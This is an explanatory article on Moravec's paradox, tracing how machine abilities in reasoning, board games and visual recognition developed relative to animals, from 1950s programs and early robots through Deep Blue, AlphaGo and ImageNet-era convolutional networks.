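# Machine capability and animal brains: how the hard problems of artificial intelligence have changed since the 1950s

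## The claim that computers fail at what animals find easy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people and animals use intelligence to do. Starting in the 1950s, AI programs did well at tasks that educated adults find hard, such as proving theorems, but for decades they did badly at tasks that a toddler or a dog finds easy, such as crossing a cluttered room. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described it in a 1988 book.

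The paradox describes today's machines less well than those of 1988. Artificial neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that engineers train on examples, have since mastered much of perception and then much of language and mathematics. How far they have closed the gap with animals depends on the skill and the date.

### Theorems and wooden blocks

By 1956 one program could prove difficult theorems in logic, and by 1961 another could do calculus at college level. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noted in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that neither program contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them much alike.

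Bobrow's *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964) described STUDENT, a program that read algebra story problems in a restricted form of English and solved them. O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a textbook chapter on the program, gives an example in which the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. STUDENT correctly answered 162, which is 2 × (0.2 × 45)², a calculation for which many adults would want pencil and paper.

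Around 1970, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) remembered the outcome as a shock. The reasoning programs roughly matched first-year college students in quality and speed. The best robot programs needed hours to locate a few blocks on a table and lift them, and they often did not manage it at all.

Minsky had worked on one of these robots with his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, and the book's section *Easy Things Are Hard* describes the work. The programs that looked for the edges of blocks in the camera's picture did not work well enough alone, so the team added others that used touch sensors in the fingers to confirm where each block was. Other programs steered the hand around obstacles, planned the building, and checked after each step that it had gone as planned. In all, there were hundreds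 of programs. The team even needed a separate solution to keep the robot from taking blocks out of the tower to reuse them.

In 1973, the Edinburgh robot Freddy could assemble a toy car and a toy boat from a jumbled heap of wooden parts in about 16 hours, using one camera and a simple gripper. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* attributes the slowness to the limited computing power available for controlling movement; the main computer initially had less than 200 kilobytes of memory. The builders wanted Freddy to do a few tasks roughly as a five-year-old would, but according to National Museums Scotland, which now exhibits the robot, they found that they had underestimated a five-year-old's abilities. When they taught Freddy to put scattered pieces into a box, it tried to tidy away the box as well.

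### How Moravec and others put it

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, had the impression that in the early 1970s some creators of successful reasoning programs blamed roboticists, not the problem, for the field's difficulties, and suspected that robotics attracted weaker minds. As demonstrations accumulated, he wrote, it became clear that computers could fairly easily reach adult level "in solving problems on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

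Gurevich and Blass (2024) reprint the passage at length in *On logic and generative AI*. A common version, quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), omits the words "in solving problems". The omission makes the claim slightly too broad, because a program that solves one kind of problem from an intelligence test may not be able to pass the test.

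Others said much the same. Minsky said that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging". The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

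The claim seems somewhat less paradoxical if one asks who finds a task hard. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on how the two differ, warns against treating difficulty for people as a measure of complexity. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is much harder for a person than recognising a friend in a photograph, but the reason may lie more in people than in the tasks. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several years of work, and every digit past the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec, who gives this example, estimated in 1991 that ordinary computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception and movement. The last figure is by far the least certain, because it rests on an extrapolation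 from the retina to the whole brain.

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s. Programs did not match people at outlining objects in images until the 2010s, according to *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024).

Moravec's explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had barely started on reasoning. Minsky pointed instead to the variety of knowledge involved. An expert needs a lot of knowledge of a few kinds, and a programmer who has found a good way to represent one kind can keep adding to it. A child building a house of blocks has to combine knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and each of these may need its own representation.

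### Neurons, artificial networks and training

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. A typical neuron receives input from other neurons on its branches. When the combined input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse along a fibre called the axon towards other cells. The junction where one neuron acts on the next is called a synapse. At most synapses, the arriving pulse releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and their strength changes with activity, which is one of the main ways animals learn.

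An artificial neural network copies the outline of this arrangement. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and strengths w₁, w₂ and so on, the output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

and this number becomes an input for further units. Each adjustable strength is a parameter.

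Training sets the parameters, usually starting from random values. For each example, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out whether raising each parameter would increase or reduce the error, and then changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a single unit has inputs 1 and 2 with strengths 0.5 and −0.1, so its output is 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.49. Raising either strength would reduce the error, and raising the second would reduce it twice as fast because its input is twice as large, so the program might add 0.07 to the first and 0.14 to the second. The strengths are now 0.57 and 0.04, the output is 0.65, and the squared error is about 0.12.

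Large networks go through the same procedure with billions of parameters. Backpropagation makes this practical by working out, in one backward pass through the network, which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The right answer can be a label someone gave a photograph or the next word of a text.

Brains and artificial networks both consist of many simple elements and store much of what they have learned in the strengths of the connections between them. But neurons send pulses whose timing matters, come in many types, and respond to chemicals that spread well beyond a single synapse. Biologists have found nothing in the brain that does exactly what backpropagation does. An animal also starts life with much of its wiring in place and keeps learning as it acts, whereas engineers usually train a network first and then freeze its parameters. Mitchell objected to calling what machines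 do "learning" because a person who has learned something can normally use it in a new setting, and the machines she was writing about in 2021 often could not.

### Sizes of nervous systems and speeds of computers

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. The fly has nearly 500 times as many as the worm, the mouse about 500 times as many as the fly, and the human more than 1,000 times as many as the mouse.

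Older writing on robots uses rounder figures. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1985) gave worms and slugs a thousand neurons, the smartest insects a million, and animals with near-human behaviour a hundred billion. These figures are good enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons, but neuron counts are a poor guide to ability, since an African elephant has about 257 billion, three times the human number. The nearest counterpart of a parameter is a synapse, and a human brain has roughly 100 trillion of them.

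The older literature measures computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalled that research robots had only about one MIPS for decades, until around 1990, and that on such machines a single image filled the memory and a serious analysis of it took hours.

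Researchers now count arithmetic operations instead of instructions. A FLOP is one operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is used to measure the total computation needed to train a network. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second. MIPS cannot be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because one instruction may only move a number while another, on a modern chip, performs many operations at once.

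A unit in a neural network with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2,000 floating-point operations (FLOP). At two operations per parameter, a network that uses each of a billion parameters once needs about 2 billion FLOP to produce a single output. A computer running at one MIPS, or one million instructions per second, would have taken more than half an hour to do this, even if every instruction had completed one operation and the parameters had fitted into its memory.

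### Three separate claims

People who cite Moravec's paradox often run together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

- **Early machines lagged behind animals in perception and movement, though some of their programs reasoned at adult level.** For blocks and toy cars the evidence is good, if mostly from the people who built the robots. For vision, navigation and walking it takes dates, and a comparison with what an animal or a child does on a similar task.
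- **The hard problems later shifted towards higher cognition**, that is, towards language, abstract reasoning, mathematics and long-range planning, all of them recent in evolution. This would be wrong if machines learned to write essays and prove new theorems while they still could not handle objects as well as an animal does. It might also hold for a few years only, and then stop holding.
- **All this happened far faster than evolution.** Moravec's figure, from 2000, is ten million times faster. He found that the capacity of large computers grew about as much in each decade as the largest nervous systems had grown in each hundred million years. But he was setting bits of memory against neurons, and a computer can have plenty of memory and still be unable to stack blocks.

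In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. He says researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like picking hit songs. A handful of famous skills cannot answer that objection, but they can establish when machines acquired each skill and how well they perform it.

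### What counts as reaching human or animal level

The frontier of machine capability is the boundary between what the best machines can and cannot do reliably at a given date. Whether a skill lies inside it depends on the measure used, usually average score, reliability, transfer or cost.

The average score on a standard test, or benchmark, is the easiest measure to obtain and to over-interpret. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on several well-known tests of reading and language. Mitchell pointed out that these people were typically paid online workers, and that programs could succeed on many of the tests by using shortcuts, which are statistical associations that lead to the right answer without the skill the test is named after.

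An average score may also hide quite different strengths and weaknesses. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compares children with two AI agents on the same tasks in a simulated world. Both agents beat the average child at simple navigation but did worse at going round a transparent barrier. On a task that rewarded waiting, one agent succeeded, while the other agent and the average child did poorly. These mixed results make it hard to give a simple answer to whether the agents had reached the level of a child.

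Reliability matters most for machines that move. Moravec reported that factory customers routinely rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. The robots had to run for six months between mistakes. Even a robot that succeeds at 99 grasps in 100 has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 grasps without a failure, if the failures are independent.

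Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from training. In *A Versatile Computer Controlled Assembly System*, Ambler et al. (1975) described a similar goal for Freddy. They wanted a user to be able to think up a new assembly, spend a few hours showing the machine the parts and how they fit together, and then leave it to work alone. They achieved this for simple structures, which was impressive for its time, but each new kit still needed hours of instruction.

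A machine can complete a task but need a lot of time, money or energy to do it. Freddy took 16 hours to build the car and the boat, but it would have passed a test that recorded only success or failure. The factory robots Moravec described, which steered by bar codes and walls, worked well enough technically, but most buyers lost interest when they realised they would have to pay an experienced programmer to install one or change its route.

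## Board games, from checkers in the 1950s to Go

In 1988, Moravec gave checkers as an example of something that computers could easily do at adult level. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a computer playing checkers in 1952, and by 1955 he had a program that improved with practice. But "easily" needs some qualification, even for board games, because no machine beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and no program beat a top professional at Go until 2016.

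### How a program looks ahead

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, outlined the standard method for chess programs in 1949. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, as far ahead as time allows. The result is a tree of positions. The program scores the positions at the tips of the branches and then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose whatever is best for itself.

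A simple way to score a position is to count pieces. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel valued a king at three and an ordinary piece at two. If the program has two kings and five ordinary pieces (16 points) and the opponent has one king and six ordinary pieces (15 points), the piece score is +1. Samuel added smaller terms for features such as mobility and control of the centre.

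Suppose the program can make three moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The six resulting positions have these scores, where a higher number is better for the program:

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| B | −4 | +9 | −4 |
| C | +2 | +4 | +2 |

Move B could lead to the best position, worth +9, but a sensible opponent would choose the other reply, so the program plays A, which guarantees at least +3.

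The program can find this answer without looking at all six positions. Once it has calculated that A is worth +3, it can drop B after finding the reply worth −4 and C after finding the reply worth +2, because the remaining replies cannot make either move better than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel gave the example of a game with eight moves in every position. Looking ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) would mean examining about a billion positions, which would take over 1,000 hours. Ideal pruning would reduce this to about 66,000 positions and five minutes. Real savings are smaller because the program gets the full benefit only if it examines the best moves first, and these are not known in advance.

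Even with pruning, the number of positions grows very quickly. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 half-moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, sequences of moves in chess and 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, in Go. No computer could search either game to the end.

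The difference matters at shallow depths too. Looking 12 half-moves ahead in chess means examining about 3.7 billion positions with ideal pruning. A machine that examines 200 million positions a second could do this in about 18 seconds. In Go, the same depth means examining about 490 trillion positions, and the same machine would need four weeks for each move.

### Samuel's program and its reputation

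Samuel's program usually looked at least three half-moves ahead and took about 30 seconds a move. It followed captures further, up to 20 half-moves, because a piece count in the middle of an exchange is misleading.

It also adjusted its own scoring. After each move it compared its earlier score for the position with the score it got by searching further ahead. It gave more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour if the later score was higher, and less if it was lower. For practice, two versions of the program played each other. One kept changing its weights, while the other kept the same weights for a whole game and copied the first if the first won. The program used 16 terms at a time, chosen from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. He knew of no satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

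After 28 practice games, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", but it had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

The public came to believe that Samuel's program was much better than this. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. In an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the later checkers program Chinook, says that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and that he lost the game by giving away a king. The program then blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. The next year Nealey won a six-game rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight.

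Samuel acknowledged in 1967 that his checkers program could not outplay masters. But the belief that computers had mastered the game persisted. In 1992, while explaining why Schaeffer had been refused a grant, a Canadian funding official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved checkers thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's group first solved the game in 2007 by proving that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw.

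Moravec's statement about checkers is correct if "adult level" means the level of an ordinary adult player. Computers reached that level by about 1960 but did not consistently beat the best players until the 1990s.

### Chess, from Bernstein's program to Deep Blue

Alex Bernstein's 1958 chess program ran on an IBM 704, the model Samuel used, and "played atrociously", according to Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. That year Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write a theorem-proving program in 1956, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

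Many early chess programs tried to imitate human thinking. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credits the program Chess 4.5 with showing, in the late 1970s, that concentrating on speed might be more fruitful. Belle, a machine that Bell Laboratories built specially for chess, reached the level of a US national master in the early 1980s. A computer beat a grandmaster in 1977 at blitz, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, but none did so at normal tournament speed until 11 years later.

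People could also adapt to an opponent's weaknesses much better than programs could. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master, won all four of his games against Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program about as strong as he was.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine for which Hsu designed the chess chips, had a similar problem in its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won the opening game in 1996, but the score was level after four games, and Kasparov, who had found its weaknesses by then, won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu's team put more chess knowledge into the chips. They also made the weight of each feature of a position adjustable in software, and they used this to change the machine's play between games.

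The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It normally searched about 12 half-moves ahead, and up to about 40 when one side kept forcing the other's replies. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. After three draws he resigned the sixth game on 11 May, and Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½.

Kasparov said that he saw signs of an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's play, and at times he suspected that people were feeding it ideas. Its builders did not claim that it was intelligent. Moravec thought that Kasparov might be the better judge, because engineers who know how a machine works see only the mechanism. He may be right, but a chess player's impression of a mind is weak evidence of how well the machine would do at anything other than chess.

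### Moravec's use of Deep Blue

Moravec also used the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one position. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so for chess alone it was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. Moravec had estimated from the retina that matching a whole human brain would take about 100 million MIPS, roughly 30 times as much. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the near-equal match supported his estimate.

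The support is weak. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/10 or 1/100 might have seemed just as plausible. Hsu put the work at up to 40,000 instructions per position, which would make Deep Blue equivalent to up to about 8 million MIPS, or 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Champion-level chess also doesn't require a fixed amount of computation. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a personal computer that examined roughly 8 million positions a second. By Moravec's arithmetic that is about 1/800 of a brain, and it would be odd to conclude that Kramnik used his brain much less efficiently than Kasparov.

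By 1998 chess was ahead of machine vision partly because it had more powerful hardware, and not only because it was an easier problem. In Moravec's history of computer speed, AI programs ran for decades on computers of about 1 MIPS. Chess was the main visible exception, because it brought so much publicity that computer companies lent or built their best machines for it. Over forty years, the number of move sequences that chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. A typical AI or robotics program had about 500 MIPS in 1998, and Deep Blue had the equivalent of several thousand times as much computing power.

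The earlier comparison is fairer because the computers had similar speeds. Samuel's checkers program played better than the average person on a computer that ran at less than 1 MIPS, and the robots that took hours to pick up blocks around 1970 had computers of about that speed. So the paradox still holds for moderately good play, but world-class chess took four decades of work and a purpose-built machine.

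### Go and the problem of judging a position

A much faster Deep Blue would probably still have played Go badly. Go has more possible moves per turn than chess, but the bigger problem was that nobody knew how to score its positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate. In Go, all the stones are alike, the players compete to surround territory, and a stone's value can depend on fights that end dozens of moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no one found hand-written scoring rules that worked well.

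In the 2000s programmers partly solved this problem by having their programs play many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and average the results. The method brought Go programs to strong amateur level, where they remained until DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo.

AlphaGo still searched, but it used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. The networks took in the board as a 19 × 19 image and were of a kind that had recently done well at recognising objects in photographs. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the training had several stages:

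1. A "policy network" learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. It got 57 per cent right on games it had not seen, against 44 per cent for the best earlier system.
2. A copy of this network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position. At first it memorised the results of particular games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team solved this by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each.

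The improved policy network won 85 per cent of its games, without looking ahead, against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. Much of what people call reasoning in Go may therefore be closer to perception, with a trained player recognising a promising move at sight. If so, it is less surprising that programs could not beat the best Go players until neural networks had become good at recognising images.

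The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, a result that people in the field had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. It examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, though its networks needed far more computation for each one.

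### AlphaZero and learning without human games

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that the program started from random play and later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero's single network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search guided by the network then gives a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

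(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. So the network learns to produce at once what previously took a search, and the next search starts from a better network.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each game and played 100 games against a leading program in each:

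| Game | Practice games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60–0–40 |

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some chess programmers complained that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a later 1,000-game match cited in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the practice games.

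Lee Sedol has probably played about 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). AlphaGo learned from 100 million or more before it faced him, at least 2,000 times as many. AlphaGo Zero needed far fewer, about 4.9 million according to Yicai Global's *AlphaGo Zero Beats Its Forerunner in 100 Bouts of Go*, though still about a hundred times Lee's total. Lee also had teachers and could study other people's games, so the number of games he played understates his experience. Even so, these programs surpassed people by practising on a scale no person could.

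### Known rules and cheap practice

Samuel chose a game partly because its rules were definite and known, and he noted that many problems of economic importance did not meet this condition. AlphaZero also depended on known rules. Silver and colleagues gave it perfect knowledge of them, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, detect the end of a game and determine who had won. A robot pushing a cup across a table has no comparable set of rules for working out exactly where the cup will stop.

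In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan makes a similar point about reasoning. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out for certain which ones it won, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate and accurate verdict on each. On this view, success at chess is a poor guide to reasoning in general. He also says that for a chess-playing robot, choosing the moves is easier than physically making them. For Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a member of the team sat at the board and moved the pieces or placed the stones.

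A program can also practice a board game very quickly, and losing does no damage. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during training, at about 1,350 a second. A single robot arm that attempted one grasp every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 14 years to make that many attempts.

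## Recognising objects, from the perceptron to image tests of 2026

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, invented a learning machine called the perceptron in 1957. The networks that evaluated Go positions for AlphaGo descend from it. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) tried to explain how a brain whose wiring is largely random at birth could learn to recognise things.

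### The perceptron

The simplest perceptron has a "retina" of points that are either on or off. Each association cell receives signals from a random selection of these points, some of which excite it while others inhibit it, and it fires if the total reaches a threshold. The association cells feed response cells, and the response cell with the strongest input suppresses the others and determines the machine's answer.

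Learning changes how strongly each association cell acts on the responses. In one version, the active cells that feed the winning response gain strength and the inactive ones lose the same total amount. If ten cells feed that response and four are active, each of the four gains one unit and each of the other six loses two-thirds of a unit. The same response is then more likely to win the next time a similar pattern appears.

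This rule strengthens whichever response occurs, so a trainer has to force the right one. Over the next few years, Rosenblatt developed the rule that textbooks now teach, which changes the strengths only after a mistake. Suppose a unit answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Its inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and its strengths are 0.2, −0.5 and −0.4, so the sum is −0.2 and it answers "no". If the right answer is "yes", the rule multiplies each input by a fraction, say 0.3, and adds the result to the matching strength. The strengths become 0.5, −0.5 and −0.1, the sum rises to 0.4, and the unit now answers "yes". The second strength stays the same because its input was 0. After a wrong "yes", the rule subtracts instead. If some set of strengths classifies all the training examples correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

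In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded the work, demonstrated a simulated perceptron on an IBM 704. After 50 trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt's group then built the Mark I Perceptron, which had 400 photocells for a retina and electric motors that turned dials to adjust the connection strengths. It learned to distinguish simple shapes and letters.

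Rosenblatt knew from the start that the simple perceptron had a serious weakness, which was that it grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina rather than by their outlines. A square in the top left corner has no points in common with the same square in the bottom right, so training on one does not help the perceptron recognise the other. His fuller design added a layer of cells, each connected mainly to a cluster of neighbouring points, which he thought would help to detect contours.

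### Exclusive-or

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert worked out mathematically what such machines could not do. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs have strengths w₁ and w₂, and let the unit answer "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. It then has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the answer is "no", so θ ≥ 0.
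- With only the first on, the answer is "yes", so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second on, the answer is "yes", so w₂ > θ.
- With both on, the answer is "no", so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No amount of training can therefore find strengths that work.

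An intermediate layer solves the problem. One unit fires if either input is on, another fires only if both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Rosenblatt's machine could do this too, if an association cell happened to be connected to both points. But Minsky and Papert showed that this solution scales badly. The machine can tell whether the number of lit points on a retina is odd only if at least one association cell is connected to every point. Deciding whether a figure is in one piece also takes cells with more and more connections as the retina grows. People find this hard too. The cover of their book shows two similar mazelike figures, only one of which is in one piece, and few readers can tell which at a glance.

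Researchers knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good way to train them. Backpropagation became the usual method only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

### Frogs, cats and a summer at MIT

Meanwhile, biologists were finding that animals' eyes begin to sort visual information before it reaches the brain. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of the animal. Some fibres responded to edges and others to a general dimming of the light. One type responded best to a small dark object moving into view, and hardly at all when the whole background moved. A moving fly would be such an object, and a frog will starve if the flies around it stay still.

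David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They had little success with spots of light. Then a neuron fired as they pushed a glass slide into the projector, because the edge of the slide cast a faint moving line. They found that some neurons, which they named simple cells, responded to a bar or an edge at one angle in one place, while others, which they named complex cells, responded to a bar or an edge at one angle anywhere within a small area. In 1962 they suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells, and that each simple cell combines signals from several cells that respond to spots.

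At MIT, Papert (1966) took a different approach in *The Summer Vision Project*. He planned for the laboratory's summer workers to write programs that would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", and eventually name the objects. By the end of July the programs were to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August they were to move on to cigarette packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. Each programmer had a part to write, such as finding regions of constant colour or tracing their boundaries. Rules supplied by hand would then match a region's properties to the description of an object, such as a cylinder.

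The project has become a standard joke about early AI, in which somebody assigns vision to a student for the summer. The memo was a little more modest, asking for only "a significant part of a visual system", though it described the work as a landmark. But its goal of recognising objects such as cups by August was still far too optimistic. More than two years later, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) was still describing vision work in detail, and the laboratory's robot still had trouble with the edges of plain blocks.

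### How a convolutional network works

The convolutional network, the design that eventually succeeded, slides a small grid of strengths, called a filter, across the picture. Suppose that bright pixels count as 1 and dark pixels as 0, and that the filter is three pixels by three, with the strengths −1, 0 and 1 in each row. At every position the network multiplies each pixel by the strength over it and adds the nine products. Where the picture is evenly bright, each row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the total is 0. Where a dark area meets a bright one, with pixels 0, 0 and 1 in each row, each row gives 1 and the total is 3. This filter picks out vertical edges with the bright side on the right, wherever they are in the picture. In practice, training sets the strengths.

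Using one filter everywhere saves many parameters. A unit with its own connection to every pixel of a 200 × 200 picture needs 40,000 parameters, and a layer with one such unit for each position needs 1.6 billion, whereas the filter needs nine. Sharing the filter also deals with much of Rosenblatt's overlap problem, because what the network learns about an edge in one corner applies in all the others.

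The next step, pooling, keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so moving an object by a pixel or two makes little difference. Later layers slide their own filters over the results and can respond to combinations of edges, then to parts such as wheels or eyes. The last layer gives each category a score.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, based his neocognitron (1980) on Hubel and Wiesel's findings. It alternated layers modelled on simple cells, which detect a feature in one place, with layers modelled on complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. It learned to tell a few digits apart from unlabelled examples. Its resemblance to the brain is only partial, because it copies connection strengths from one part of the visual field to another, which a cortex has no way of doing.

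Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989, using 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters and misread 5 per cent of 2,007 new digits. By 1998 a system built around a later version was reading several million bank cheques a day.

Digits are an easy case because there are only ten of them and they come in black and white. For photographs, most researchers continued to hand-design the features their programs looked for. A large network would have needed far more labelled pictures than anyone had, and more computing power than most laboratories could afford.

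### ImageNet and AlexNet

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web that online workers had checked and sorted into categories. It eventually held 14 million photographs. An annual contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and succeeded if any of them matched the label.

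In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its layout was similar to that of LeCun's 1989 network, but it had about 60 million parameters, some 6,000 times as many. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. To stop the network from memorising the pictures, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies, and randomly switched off half the units in some layers at each training step.

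| Year | Error of the winning entry (five guesses) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Convolutional network, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Convolutional networks, up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Several convolutional networks combined |
| 2017 | 2.3% | Several convolutional networks combined |

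With extra training pictures, AlexNet's error rate fell to 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival team. Within two years, nearly every serious entry was a convolutional network.

People usually compare these figures with a human error rate of 5.1 per cent, which comes from one man, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more, taking about a minute over each, with the list of categories and some example photographs on the screen. A second volunteer, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12 per cent wrong. The winning network of 2014 had an error rate of 6.8 per cent on Karpathy's 1,500 pictures, and in 2015 several networks had error rates below 5.1 per cent on the contest's full test.

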